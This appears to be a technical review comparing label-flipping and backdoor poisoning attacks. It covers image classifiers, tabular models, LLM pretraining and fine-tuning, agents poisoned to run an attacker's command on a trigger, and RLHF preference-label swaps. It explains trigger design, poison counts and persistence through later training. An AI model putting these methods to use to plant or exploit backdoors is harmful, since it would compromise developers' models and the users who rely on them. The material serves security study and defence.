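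This attacker ran the whole training process and sometimes adjusted its settings so that the model would learn the backdoor. Someone who can only poison the data can do nearly as well. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned pictures out of 50,000 were enough. By comparison, an attacker relabelling trucks as deer has to flip about 2,500 labels before most of the trucks are mislabelled.

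### Why a trigger can need fewer examples

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of trucks and the attacker relabels 50 of them as deer. If the 50 have nothing else in common, the model cannot tell them from the other 950 by any general rule. The best it can do, short of memorising pictures one by one, is to give every truck a 95% probability of "truck" and 5% of "deer". Its answer is still "truck" every time, and its average loss on these pictures is

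−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Now suppose that the same 50 pictures, and no others, have a patch. All 950 pictures without the patch have the label "truck", and all 50 with it have the label "deer". The rule "trucks are trucks, but a patch means deer" fits all 1,000 examples and can bring the loss close to zero. Because it is one rule instead of 50 separate exceptions, a model can learn it early and apply it to trucks outside the training set.

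As with a one-class flip, the attacker needs a majority of the labels, but only among the examples that carry the trigger, and the attacker supplies all of those. If the developer adds 9,000 correctly labelled trucks, the plain flips shrink from 5% of the class to 0.5%, but all the patched pictures are still labelled deer. Because a majority is enough, Peng and colleagues leave the correct label on some of the triggered pictures, typically aiming for about 60% with the target label. This makes the backdoor harder to spot, but a single trigger is sometimes too weak, so they combine several.

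The same example explains why a backdoor costs so little clean accuracy. Trucks without a patch all have correct labels, so training has no reason to move them towards "deer". In a linear model, one can see this in the arithmetic. For each training picture, the gradient for the weight that connects a pixel to a class is

(predicted probability of the class − 1 if it is the labelled class, otherwise 0) × (brightness of the pixel)

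Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for the trigger is always black in clean digits. If black is encoded as zero, clean images contribute nothing to the gradient for that pixel's weight, so only poisoned images change it. When the trained model processes a clean digit, it multiplies that weight by zero, so the weight has no effect. The poisoned images also shift the weights for the rest of the image a little, which slightly lowers accuracy on clean digits.

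Deep networks seem to do something similar. Some of the digit networks had first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer responded only to signs with the sticker.

The standard backdoor attack depends on false labels. Turner and colleagues tested a version that added the trigger only to images already in the target class and left their labels unchanged. A network can recognise those images from their content, so it has little need to rely on the trigger. Even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

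Khan and Abusaqer tested a backdoor on the same models as their random label flips, using a white square as the trigger and class 0 as the target. The table shows the results when each attack poisoned 5% of the training set, or 400 pictures. Losses are in percentage points of clean accuracy, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Dataset | Model | Loss from flips | Loss from backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor (%) |
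|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 2.40 | −0.05 | 98.6 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 2.75 | 0.70 | 99.6 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.55 | −0.05 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 1.90 | 0.65 | 96.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 5.15 | 0.50 | 99.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.00 | 99.2 |

Random label flips hardly affected the random forest, yet it learned the backdoor about as well as the other models did. Voting among its trees outweighs scattered false labels, but it doesn't help when most of the trees were trained on the same patch with the same label. Resistance to label noise is therefore not evidence of resistance to backdoors.

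This comparison somewhat favours the backdoor, because the flips were scattered over all classes and had no particular target. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) offers a fairer one. Ten simulated participants trained a network on hand-drawn sketches. In one attack, malicious participants relabelled their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they added a small white pattern to a fifth of their drawings and labelled those "doughnut". The effect in the table is the share of clean circles classified as doughnuts for the label flip, and the attack success rate over all nine other classes for the backdoor.

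| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share poisoned | Effect (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.4–0.6 | 97.6 |
| Flip | 296 | 21.4% of circles | 0.6 | 97.7 |
| Flip | 888 | 64.3% of circles | 12.6 | 96.5 |
| Flip | 1,381 | 100% of circles | 97.8 | 87.9 |
| Backdoor | 242 | 2.0% of all drawings | 0.7 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor | 843 | 6.8% of all drawings | 21.9 | 97.3 |
| Backdoor | 1,234 | 10.0% of all drawings | 31.3 | 97.1 |
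| Backdoor | 2,462 | 20.0% of all drawings | 54.7 | 96.8 |

The backdoor preserved clean accuracy, but it did not clearly need fewer poisoned examples than the label flip. Both attacks had a modest effect with similar numbers of poisoned drawings (888 and 843). Flipping every circle worked far better than any version of the backdoor.

Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the weak backdoor to the participants training only the network's last layer. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the network could not learn new features to detect the pattern and could use only whatever traces of it the existing features picked up. The backdoor was also still getting stronger when training stopped after 50 rounds. So the argument from 1,000 trucks holds only if the model can easily tell T(x) from x.

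A conspicuous trigger meets that condition easily. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two models that classify rows of network traffic by reading 2,000 labelled rows alongside each query, without further training. Their trigger set some measurements to a value far outside the normal range. With ten triggered rows among the 2,000, the attack success rate was 96% to 100%. Relabelling malicious traffic as harmless without a trigger, at ten times that rate, left clean accuracy at 99% or better on one of the two datasets. They also report a 0% success rate against XGBoost, a conventional model, but they trained it on clean data, so the result doesn't measure its resistance to poisoned training data.

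### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

If clean data never contain the trigger, adding more of them should do little to protect a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, which for a large model means an implausibly large amount of text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

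They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

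A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

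The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model at its standard training length and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was no better protected.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% over the same range of dataset sizes.

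Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes 250 documents rather than five because the model has to go through a certain number of separate parameter updates that include poisoned text. In a side experiment, packing many poisoned examples into each update raised the total number of poisoned examples required, which fits this explanation. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, also raised it.

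These results do not show that 250 flipped labels would harm a large model, because every attack in the study aimed to change the model's behaviour only when a trigger was present. An attacker who wanted the 13-billion-parameter model to write gibberish all the time would have to counteract 260 billion tokens of ordinary prose, and 250 documents would almost certainly have no effect.

The constant number also doesn't apply to label flips against a classifier. The number of flips an attacker needs grows with the size of the class, so 250 would be enough only against a small class.

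The figure of 250 is also specific to this backdoor. The experiments used only three different numbers of documents, and gibberish is probably among the easier things to teach a model.

### After deployment

The two attacks put different demands on the attacker and leave different traces.

| | Label flip | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the error appears | On ordinary inputs of the affected kind | Only when the trigger is present |
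| What the attacker must do after training | Nothing | Get the trigger into an input, unless it occurs there anyway |
| Who suffers | Anyone who relies on the model for inputs of that kind | Anyone who relies on its answer to a triggered input |
| What tests on clean data show | Lower accuracy, or lower recall for one class | Usually nothing |

An attacker can easily control later inputs when they are also the person submitting them. A spammer who has backdoored a spam filter can add the trigger to their own emails without affecting other people's mail. By contrast, anyone who knows the trigger for a backdoored traffic-sign system can put a sticker on a stop sign and harm the people in the car.

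In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and poisoned their pretraining text so that a trigger would make them run a command of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that would already be present on the intended victim's machine, so the attacker would not need to touch any input after deployment. This second trigger is an exception to the usual statement that backdoors require control over both training data and later inputs.

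A label flip without a trigger cannot exempt only the attacker's messages from a spam filter. If the filter learns to let a certain kind of spam through, it does so for every spammer, including the attacker's competitors.

Gu and colleagues contrast their backdoor with an earlier attack on shared training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time. They argue that a developer would probably detect that attack because the network would perform poorly on a validation set. This is right for a class that is common in the test set, but a flip against a rare class, like a backdoor, can leave total accuracy unchanged. The flip can still be detected by measuring that class's recall on clean inputs. For a backdoor, no breakdown of the clean results will reveal f(T(x)), because none of the clean images contains the trigger.

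In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models matched clean ones on tests of general ability. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in response to a set of ordinary requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when given versions of the attack prompts without the trigger.

Backdoors sometimes lower accuracy on clean inputs. With the bomb sticker as the trigger, Gu and colleagues' network recognised 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for a network trained on clean data, while average accuracy fell by less than three points. With the flower as the trigger, the network recognised 84.7% of these signs, and average accuracy did not fall. A developer who saw the 76.3% figure would have reason to look more closely at the data, but could not tell from it that a sticker was involved.

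A label-flipping attack can still do harm even if poor test results reveal it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the developer has already paid for the training by then, so the attack still wastes their resources.

### Two meanings of "persistent"

People call both attacks "persistent", but the word can mean two things. It can mean that the error is unconditional, so the model makes it on every ordinary input of the affected kind without a trigger. This is true of label flips but not of backdoors. "Persistent" can also mean that the effect survives further training on clean data. An unconditional error can disappear after an hour of such training, while a backdoor can survive several rounds of it, even after going unused for a year.

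In theory, backdoors should be more durable than label flips. Clean training data contain many correctly labelled trucks, and training on them directly counteracts the rule "trucks are deer". The data contain no patched trucks, so the rule "a patch means deer" can fade only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters. The evidence partly supports this, but results vary a great deal between experiments.

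In the first test, Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for American signs and retrained it on clean Swedish ones, replacing the final layers and keeping the convolutional layers unchanged. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network that had never been backdoored, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived the retraining, but the trigger now lowered accuracy by about 13 points instead of producing one chosen answer. The neurons that had responded to the trigger still did so, since the retraining had not changed their layers.

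Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened backdoors slowly in some cases and almost removed them in others. They gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The attack success rate declined gradually, and how fast depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. With one way of mixing them, the backdoor faded faster at first than with another, but was stronger after 3,000 steps. In the Llama experiments, where all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

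They also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate for GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and similar training reduced the rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model to almost zero. This training directly countered the behaviour that the backdoor produced, but a real developer may not know which behaviour to train against.

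Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models in three clean stages, first on example answers, then on human preferences and finally on tasks with checkable results. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once. With the file-path trigger, the success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. With the rare-character trigger, it was 10.5% after the last stage.

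The style of the poisoned text mattered even more than the trigger. With a different style of document, but the same file-path trigger and the same share of the data, the attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time. For the most effective combination, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, though 4 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

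These backdoors took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one, with a 0.1% share coming to about 500,000. In a single run with the rare characters and 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, the final success rate was 1.4%. The results are compatible because planting a backdoor that works during pretraining is a different task from planting one that still works after the model has been trained to act as an agent.

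Older results are similarly mixed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites work in which pretraining backdoors often lasted through later training, including one that makes the model output gibberish and required poisoning only 0.001% of the data. Souly and colleagues note that in the same line of work, backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not last.

There is less evidence on flips. In the federated experiments described earlier, recall recovered once the malicious participants stopped taking part, as the theory predicts. But *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes a more persistent effect in a network with 87% accuracy, which lost about 10% on average when an attacker swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks. Several repair methods recovered part of the loss, and ordinary fine-tuning was one of the two best, but none removed the effect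 completely. False labels also had a lasting effect on the networks that first memorised random labels, which did badly even after fitting the true ones.

None of these studies put both attacks into the same model and then continued ordinary training on clean data, so they don't show which attack lasts longer. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) comes closest, with a BadNets backdoor and a label swap between two classes in one set of experiments. However, it tests methods that start from a list of known poisoned examples, which a developer who is just continuing to train does not have.

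How quickly a model forgets flipped labels also depends on which examples the attacker chose. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) trained models on one part of a dataset and then on another, and recorded when they stopped giving the labels they had learned from the first part. In an artificial dataset, the models soon forgot false labels on examples from common groups. False labels on examples from rare groups lasted about as long as correct labels on rare examples, and the models mostly still gave them when training ended. The later data contained hardly any members of those groups, so almost nothing contradicted the false labels, just as clean data do not contradict a trigger.

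## Attacks that blur the line between flips and backdoors

Whether an attacker changes labels and whether the attack uses a trigger are separate questions. Each combination of answers describes a known attack.

| | No trigger: errors on ordinary inputs | Trigger: errors when it is present |
|---|---|---|
| **False labels** | Plain label flip: truck pictures relabelled as deer | BadNets: patched truck pictures relabelled as deer |
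| **Correct labels** | Feature collision: altered deer pictures that make the model misread one particular truck | Label-consistent backdoor: altered deer pictures with a patch |

In the feature collision attack that Ali Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018, the attacker picks one picture in advance, say of a truck, and slightly alters a picture of a deer until a network's internal representations of the two are almost the same. The altered picture still looks like a deer to a person, and its label, "deer", is correct. Training on it shifts the network's decision boundary so that the network classifies the chosen truck as a deer.

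The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise treats the use of false or correct labels as a design choice within backdoor attacks, not as part of their definition.

### Backdoors with correct labels

As described earlier, a patch on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures makes a weak backdoor. An attacker can strengthen it by patching many of them. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, added a faint brightness gradient to the training images of one MNIST digit. In one test, the target digit was 4 and the gradient was twice as strong at test time as in training. The model classified 34% of other digits as 4 when a fifth of the training 4s carried the gradient, and 88% when two fifths did (about 2,400 images). Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97%.

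Barni and colleagues point out that the trigger should be sufficient for the target label but not necessary. Turner and colleagues found that when all 5,000 training pictures of a class carried the trigger, the network relied on it completely and misclassified pictures of that class that lacked it. The attack used a trigger and left every label correct, but it also caused errors on ordinary inputs.

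Their own attack needs far fewer pictures because it makes them hard for the network to recognise. In one version, an image generator blends each picture partway towards another class. In the other, which worked better, the attacker changes the pixels slightly to raise a separate network's loss on the picture, and then adds the patch. The label still looks right to a person, but the patch is the easiest thing for the network to learn. With 75 such pictures out of 50,000, the success rate passed 50% for half of the ten classes. The network's loss on these pictures without the patch stayed high throughout training, which confirms that the network was classifying them by the patch.

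Random cropping and mirroring during training made a patch in one corner almost useless. When Turner and colleagues put the patch in all four corners, cropping and mirroring made the attack stronger. They could also fade the patch in the training pictures until it was hard to see and use it at full strength on later inputs, but this required about 300 altered pictures.

Newer attacks take even less effort. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled pictures whose pixels were each changed by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The pattern added to the pictures comes from a formula, so the attacker doesn't have to train a substitute model.

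A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data. Goldblum and colleagues describe two such attacks, both of which still alter the training inputs. One changes images from the target class until a network represents them like images with the trigger. The other is a text version that uses poisoned sentences containing none of the trigger's words.

### FLIP: a backdoor made only of labels

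FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), Jha and colleagues' attack, changes only the labels of the training images. The attacker privately trains a backdoored network, then looks for labels that would make ordinary training on clean images follow the same training trajectory.

Suppose the trigger should turn trucks into deer. The attacker copies all 5,000 CIFAR-10 trucks, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer" and trains a network on the enlarged dataset. This network is the expert, and the attacker saves its parameters at intervals. From a saved point θ, the attacker takes one training step on a batch that includes triggered pictures and arrives at θ′. Then they go back to θ and take another step on the same batch, but with clean versions of the triggered pictures and with labels they can adjust. This step arrives at φ. The mismatch is

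‖θ′ − φ‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The numerator is the squared distance between the two destinations. Dividing by the squared length of the expert's step keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce the mismatch, moves to another saved point and repeats. If the mismatch were zero at every step, a network trained on clean pictures with these labels would end up with exactly the expert's parameters, and so would have its backdoor.

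During the search, a label can be a mixture of classes, but a crowd worker has to choose one. The attacker therefore scores each picture by how far its strongest wrong class exceeds its true class, and flips the labels of the highest-scoring pictures.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The stripes are a faint wave of brightness across the whole picture, and the patches are in the four corners.

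| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy (stripes) | Success, stripes | Success, four patches | Success, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 92.3 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 92.1 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 91.7 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 |

With 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the total, the stripes caused the model to classify 99.4% of trucks as deer. Clean accuracy fell 1.7 points, from 92.38% to 90.68%. The 1.8% in the paper's abstract is probably this drop as a percentage of the original accuracy.

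Relabelling 1,000 trucks at random lowers accuracy about as much as FLIP does, to 90.95%, but only 16.2% of the trucks with stripes then get the attacker's label. FLIP's flips therefore plant a backdoor in addition to doing the ordinary damage of false labels. They also look much like a one-class attack, although the method doesn't require them to fall in one class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, which audits FLIP's labels, found that 1,297 of 1,500 flips were on trucks, about a quarter of that class.

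Jha and colleagues also relabelled all 5,000 trucks, which gave a success rate of 94.9% on trucks with the trigger stripes. This isn't a backdoor, because the network misreads trucks with or without the stripes. Clean accuracy also drops to 83.0%, a loss close to the 10 points that the failure of one class in ten can cause. The success rate on triggered trucks is therefore not enough to distinguish a backdoor from a plain flip.

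### Why clean pictures can stand in for the trigger

A network can learn to respond to stripes that never appear in its training data because training uses only the gradient of each batch. That gradient is a sum over pictures, and quite different sets of pictures and labels can produce nearly the same sum.

In a linear model, for example, relabelling a truck as a deer pushes the weights for "deer" towards that picture's pixels. If the attacker chooses trucks that are slightly brighter where the stripes would fall, the relabelled trucks share that pattern of brightness, and the correctly labelled trucks offset most of their other effects on the weights.

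This is too simple for a deep network. Jha and colleagues tried flipping the trucks whose pixels best matched the stripes, and 1,000 of these flips reached only 17.9%, hardly better than random ones. FLIP matches the gradients of all the network's layers over whole batches, so the useful resemblance may lie in deeper features that people wouldn't notice in the pictures. Early in the expert's training, the gradient from FLIP's labels points the same way as the gradient from correct labels. After about 200 batches, it aligns with the backdoored network's gradient instead. The relabelled trucks also begin to merge with the deer in the network's internal representation. Jha and colleagues suggest that some pictures have an intrinsic relationship with the trigger, but they don't establish what it is.

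Three altered pixels worked poorly as a trigger. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually vary together, so there may be no set of clean pictures that singles out three isolated ones.

### How far the result carries

FLIP's success rate depends on how much of the training data the attacker can see. With 1,000 flips, it was 96.6% for an attacker who saw 80% of the data, 62.5% for one who saw 40%, and 15.7% for one who saw 20%. A labelling contractor could therefore do much more damage than a single annotator who sees only a small share of the pictures.

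Researchers disagree about how much the attacker needs to know about the model. Jha and colleagues call FLIP robust because labels designed on a 32-layer ResNet still reached an 86.9% success rate on an 18-layer one. The same labels reached only 31.1% when the victim trained just the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) retested FLIP in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* and found it highly sensitive to the victim's architecture. Across six datasets, they report that getting above a 50% success rate often reduced clean accuracy by more than 8%. FLIP therefore reached its 99.4% success rate in a favourable setting.

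The 2026 audit gives independent support for that setting. With 1,500 flips, it measured a success rate of 99.73% for the stripes, against the published 99.8%. For the patch, it measured 32.4%, against 99.9%. The 32.4% figure is weak evidence about the published result because it comes from a single run and the audit used a patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues used patches in four. Turner and colleagues' one-corner patch had also failed when training included random cropping and mirroring.

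### Passing a backdoor through a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a teacher model labels the training data for a student model, and developers had some reason to think this would filter out backdoors. Jha and colleagues gave a teacher an ordinary backdoor with a 99.9% success rate, then used that teacher to label clean pictures for a student. The backdoor's success rate in the student was 0.2%. None of the pictures carried the trigger, so the teacher labeled them correctly, and its labels contained almost no information about the backdoor.

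The variant softFLIP uses the mixed labels from FLIP's search without rounding them to a single class. The attacker can blend them with the true labels to limit the loss of accuracy. On an 18-layer ResNet, giving the true labels a weight of 0.6 produced a 95.6% success rate and a clean accuracy of 93.25%, less than a percentage point below normal. FLIP with 1,000 hard flips had a lower success rate (81.2%) and a lower clean accuracy (92.73%). Distilling on clean pictures therefore protects a developer from a teacher that merely has a backdoor, but an attacker who designs the teacher's answers can still pass a backdoor to the student.

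### Triggers that occur naturally

An attacker can avoid FLIP's search by choosing a trigger that some training pictures already contain. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, attacked models that list all the objects in a picture. In the COCO collection of everyday scenes, they deleted the label "traffic light" from every picture that contained a person, a car and a traffic light, which was 1.5% of the training pictures. Pictures with a traffic light that lacked a person or a car kept their full labels, so the model could learn to omit "traffic light" only when all three appeared together.

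Across three datasets and two kinds of model, the attack made the model miss the chosen object in 85% to 96% of the triggered pictures that a clean model got right. On COCO, the average precision over all 80 kinds of object fell only from 90.0% to 89.5% for one of the models. Combinations of fewer objects worked better, probably because a longer combination leaves more pictures that contain most but not all of its objects, and training on their correct labels pushes the model to keep detecting the chosen object.

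*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that this attack isn't a backdoor in the traditional sense, because the attacker cannot add the trigger to any clean picture at will. Chen and colleagues answer that an attacker can create a picture containing the right objects. That is true, but a car's camera will also record people, cars and traffic lights together all day without an attacker present, and the model will miss the traffic light each time. In practice, this is closer to an attack on part of a class than to a backdoor triggered by a secret patch.

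The damage also barely shows in the average precision, just as a one-class flip barely shows in overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on a 20-class dataset and found that precision for the attacked class was about 75%, compared with 93.5% under their own attack. A fall of around 20 points in one class lowers the average over 20 classes by only one point. They explain that training and test pictures come from the same population, so a feature that picks out the relabelled pictures will also appear in ordinary test pictures.

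Their attack keeps the natural trigger but reduces this side effect. They train an image generator to find a variation within the classes, such as a background colour, that a network can easily detect, and relabel the few pictures that show it most strongly. Later, the generator adds that variation to any picture the attacker chooses, which answers the objection that a natural trigger can't be added at will. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 225 pictures, or 0.5% of those outside the target class, gave a 97.9% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

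This is a quarter of the flips FLIP needed, but FLIP has to work with a trigger chosen beforehand, while Xu and colleagues can pick whichever trigger the data make easiest. In their tests, they also gave the generator the true class of each picture, which a real attacker would have to know or guess.

### A patch that made no difference

A patch can also add nothing to the effect of flipped labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) used a small network to sort about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at intersections in Melbourne into six classes. The network used spectrograms, which show a sound's energy at each frequency over time. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. In a second version, the relabelled spectrograms also carried a white square. The network then classified 94.87% of the test trucks as cars both with the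 square and without it.

Dahme concludes that a backdoor against a rare class becomes a label flip, because too few correctly labelled examples remain for the network to learn the class. The idea is plausible, but the reported figures are too inconsistent to support it.

Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would be right 84.4% of the time. The unpoisoned network was right 87.6% of the time. If it got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles, which makes it a weak baseline for measuring damage to accuracy on one of those vehicle types.

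Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings. If the network had recognised them before the attack, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by 0.027 × 95.7, or about 2.6 points, but accuracy was 87.6% both before and after. Dahme attributes the absence of this drop to ordinary variation between training runs, but gives no measurement of that variation.

A more basic problem is that Dahme reports runs with 48, 96 and 192 relabelled trucks, but a training set with only about 182 trucks, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The reported damage also hardly changed as the number of flips increased, at 95.7%, 94.9% and 95.7%.

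Even the smallest attack is hard to explain. It relabelled 26% of the trucks, well short of the 50% threshold for unmistakable examples, and left about 134 correctly labelled. The clean network mistook almost no trucks for cars after training on 182, so 134 should not be far too few. Dahme could have tested whether 134 were enough by deleting the other 48 recordings instead of relabelling them.

The network may have classified most trucks as cars before anyone poisoned it. That would explain most of these results, since accuracy would stay the same and neither extra flips nor a patch would matter much. But this contradicts the paper's figure of about 0% for the clean network, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which is right.

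The patch test has a separate weakness. The 94.87% figure equals 37 out of 39, so the test set probably held 39 trucks. The network already misclassified 37 of them without the white square, so the square could affect only the other two. Dahme did not test the patch on any other class. If patched buses and trams had also been classified as cars, that would have shown that the network had learned the trigger.

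Lost accuracy still cannot exceed the trucks' 2.7% share, because that limit is simple arithmetic. The broader point, that a trigger adds nothing once a class fails on ordinary inputs, also holds, though Jha and colleagues' relabelling of all 5,000 trucks is better evidence for it.

### Classifying an attack

A usable rule is to record what the attacker altered and, separately, when the error appears. Whether the attacker altered the labels, the inputs or both determines which checks of the training data can help. Comparing the pictures with trusted originals would expose Turner and colleagues' attack but not FLIP, which changes only the labels. Having people relabel the pictures could expose FLIP's false labels, but would miss Turner and colleagues' attack because its labels are correct.

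A tester who knows the trigger can check whether the error depends on it by running the same inputs with and without it, including inputs from classes the attacker did not relabel. The model has a backdoor if the error rate is high only with the trigger, even if the attacker changed only labels. If the rate is equally high without the trigger, the error is unconditional, even if every poisoned example carried a patch. For a natural trigger, the tester also needs to count how often it occurs in ordinary use. An error triggered by a person standing near a car and a traffic light is technically conditional, but it would occur every few minutes in city driving.

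## Flipped labels in preference training and in prompts

The labels discussed so far name a class, such as "truck" or "spam". Chatbot developers also train on preference labels. To create one, an annotator or another language model reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. An attacker flips this label by swapping the chosen and rejected answers without changing the text of either.

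Developers use these choices in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model directly to make the chosen answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than in the starting model.

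### What random swaps do

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If answers A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. With g for the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one,

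loss = ln(1 + e^−g)

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If an attacker swaps a random 20% of the labels, the earlier formula for random flips gives an observed preference for A of 74%. The loss is then lowest at a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, so A still gets the higher reward, but by less than half the original margin. Training therefore pushes the language model less strongly toward answers like A, and in RLHF that push competes with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

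### Swaps aimed at a topic or a trait

The swap rate can be high on one topic even when it is low across the whole dataset. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a dataset ask about medicines, and annotators prefer the cautious answer 90% of the time. The attacker swaps the labels on 45% of the topic's pairs, all chosen from those where the cautious answer won. The cautious answer now wins 45% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2, and the reward model scores the careless answer higher. The attacker has swapped only 0.9% of all the labels in the dataset.

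Reversing a preference about a trait, such as length, can take even fewer flipped labels, because annotators may hardly care about it. If they pick the longer answer in 48% of pairs, flipping the labels on 5% of all pairs to favour the longer answer raises that to 53%. A reward model can pick up this small bias and apply it to every topic.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack that mainly aims to make a model's answers longer. Commercial services often charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF, using about 330,000 pairs of answers that annotators had labelled for harmlessness. RankPoison starts with the pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer and keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that flipping the labels does little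 damage to safety. It then flips the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

| Training labels | Average length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4 |
| 5% swapped, picked at random among pairs where the shorter answer won | 73.5 | 57.1 | 13.7 |
| 5% swapped by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1 | 9.9 |

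The clean reward model gave the longer answer a higher score in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. The attack only cancelled the reward model's mild preference for short answers, yet the language model's answers grew by a third. When Wang and colleagues left out the step that protects safety, average length reached 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. In another test, they swapped 5% of pairs to favour answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

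None of these swaps uses a trigger. The researchers also tried limiting the swaps to questions containing the word "How", which made "How" a natural trigger without changing any prompt. The poisoned model then gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of "How" questions and 54% of other questions. Average answer length rose by about 24% with the trigger and 14% without it, so the backdoor also affected questions that lacked the trigger.

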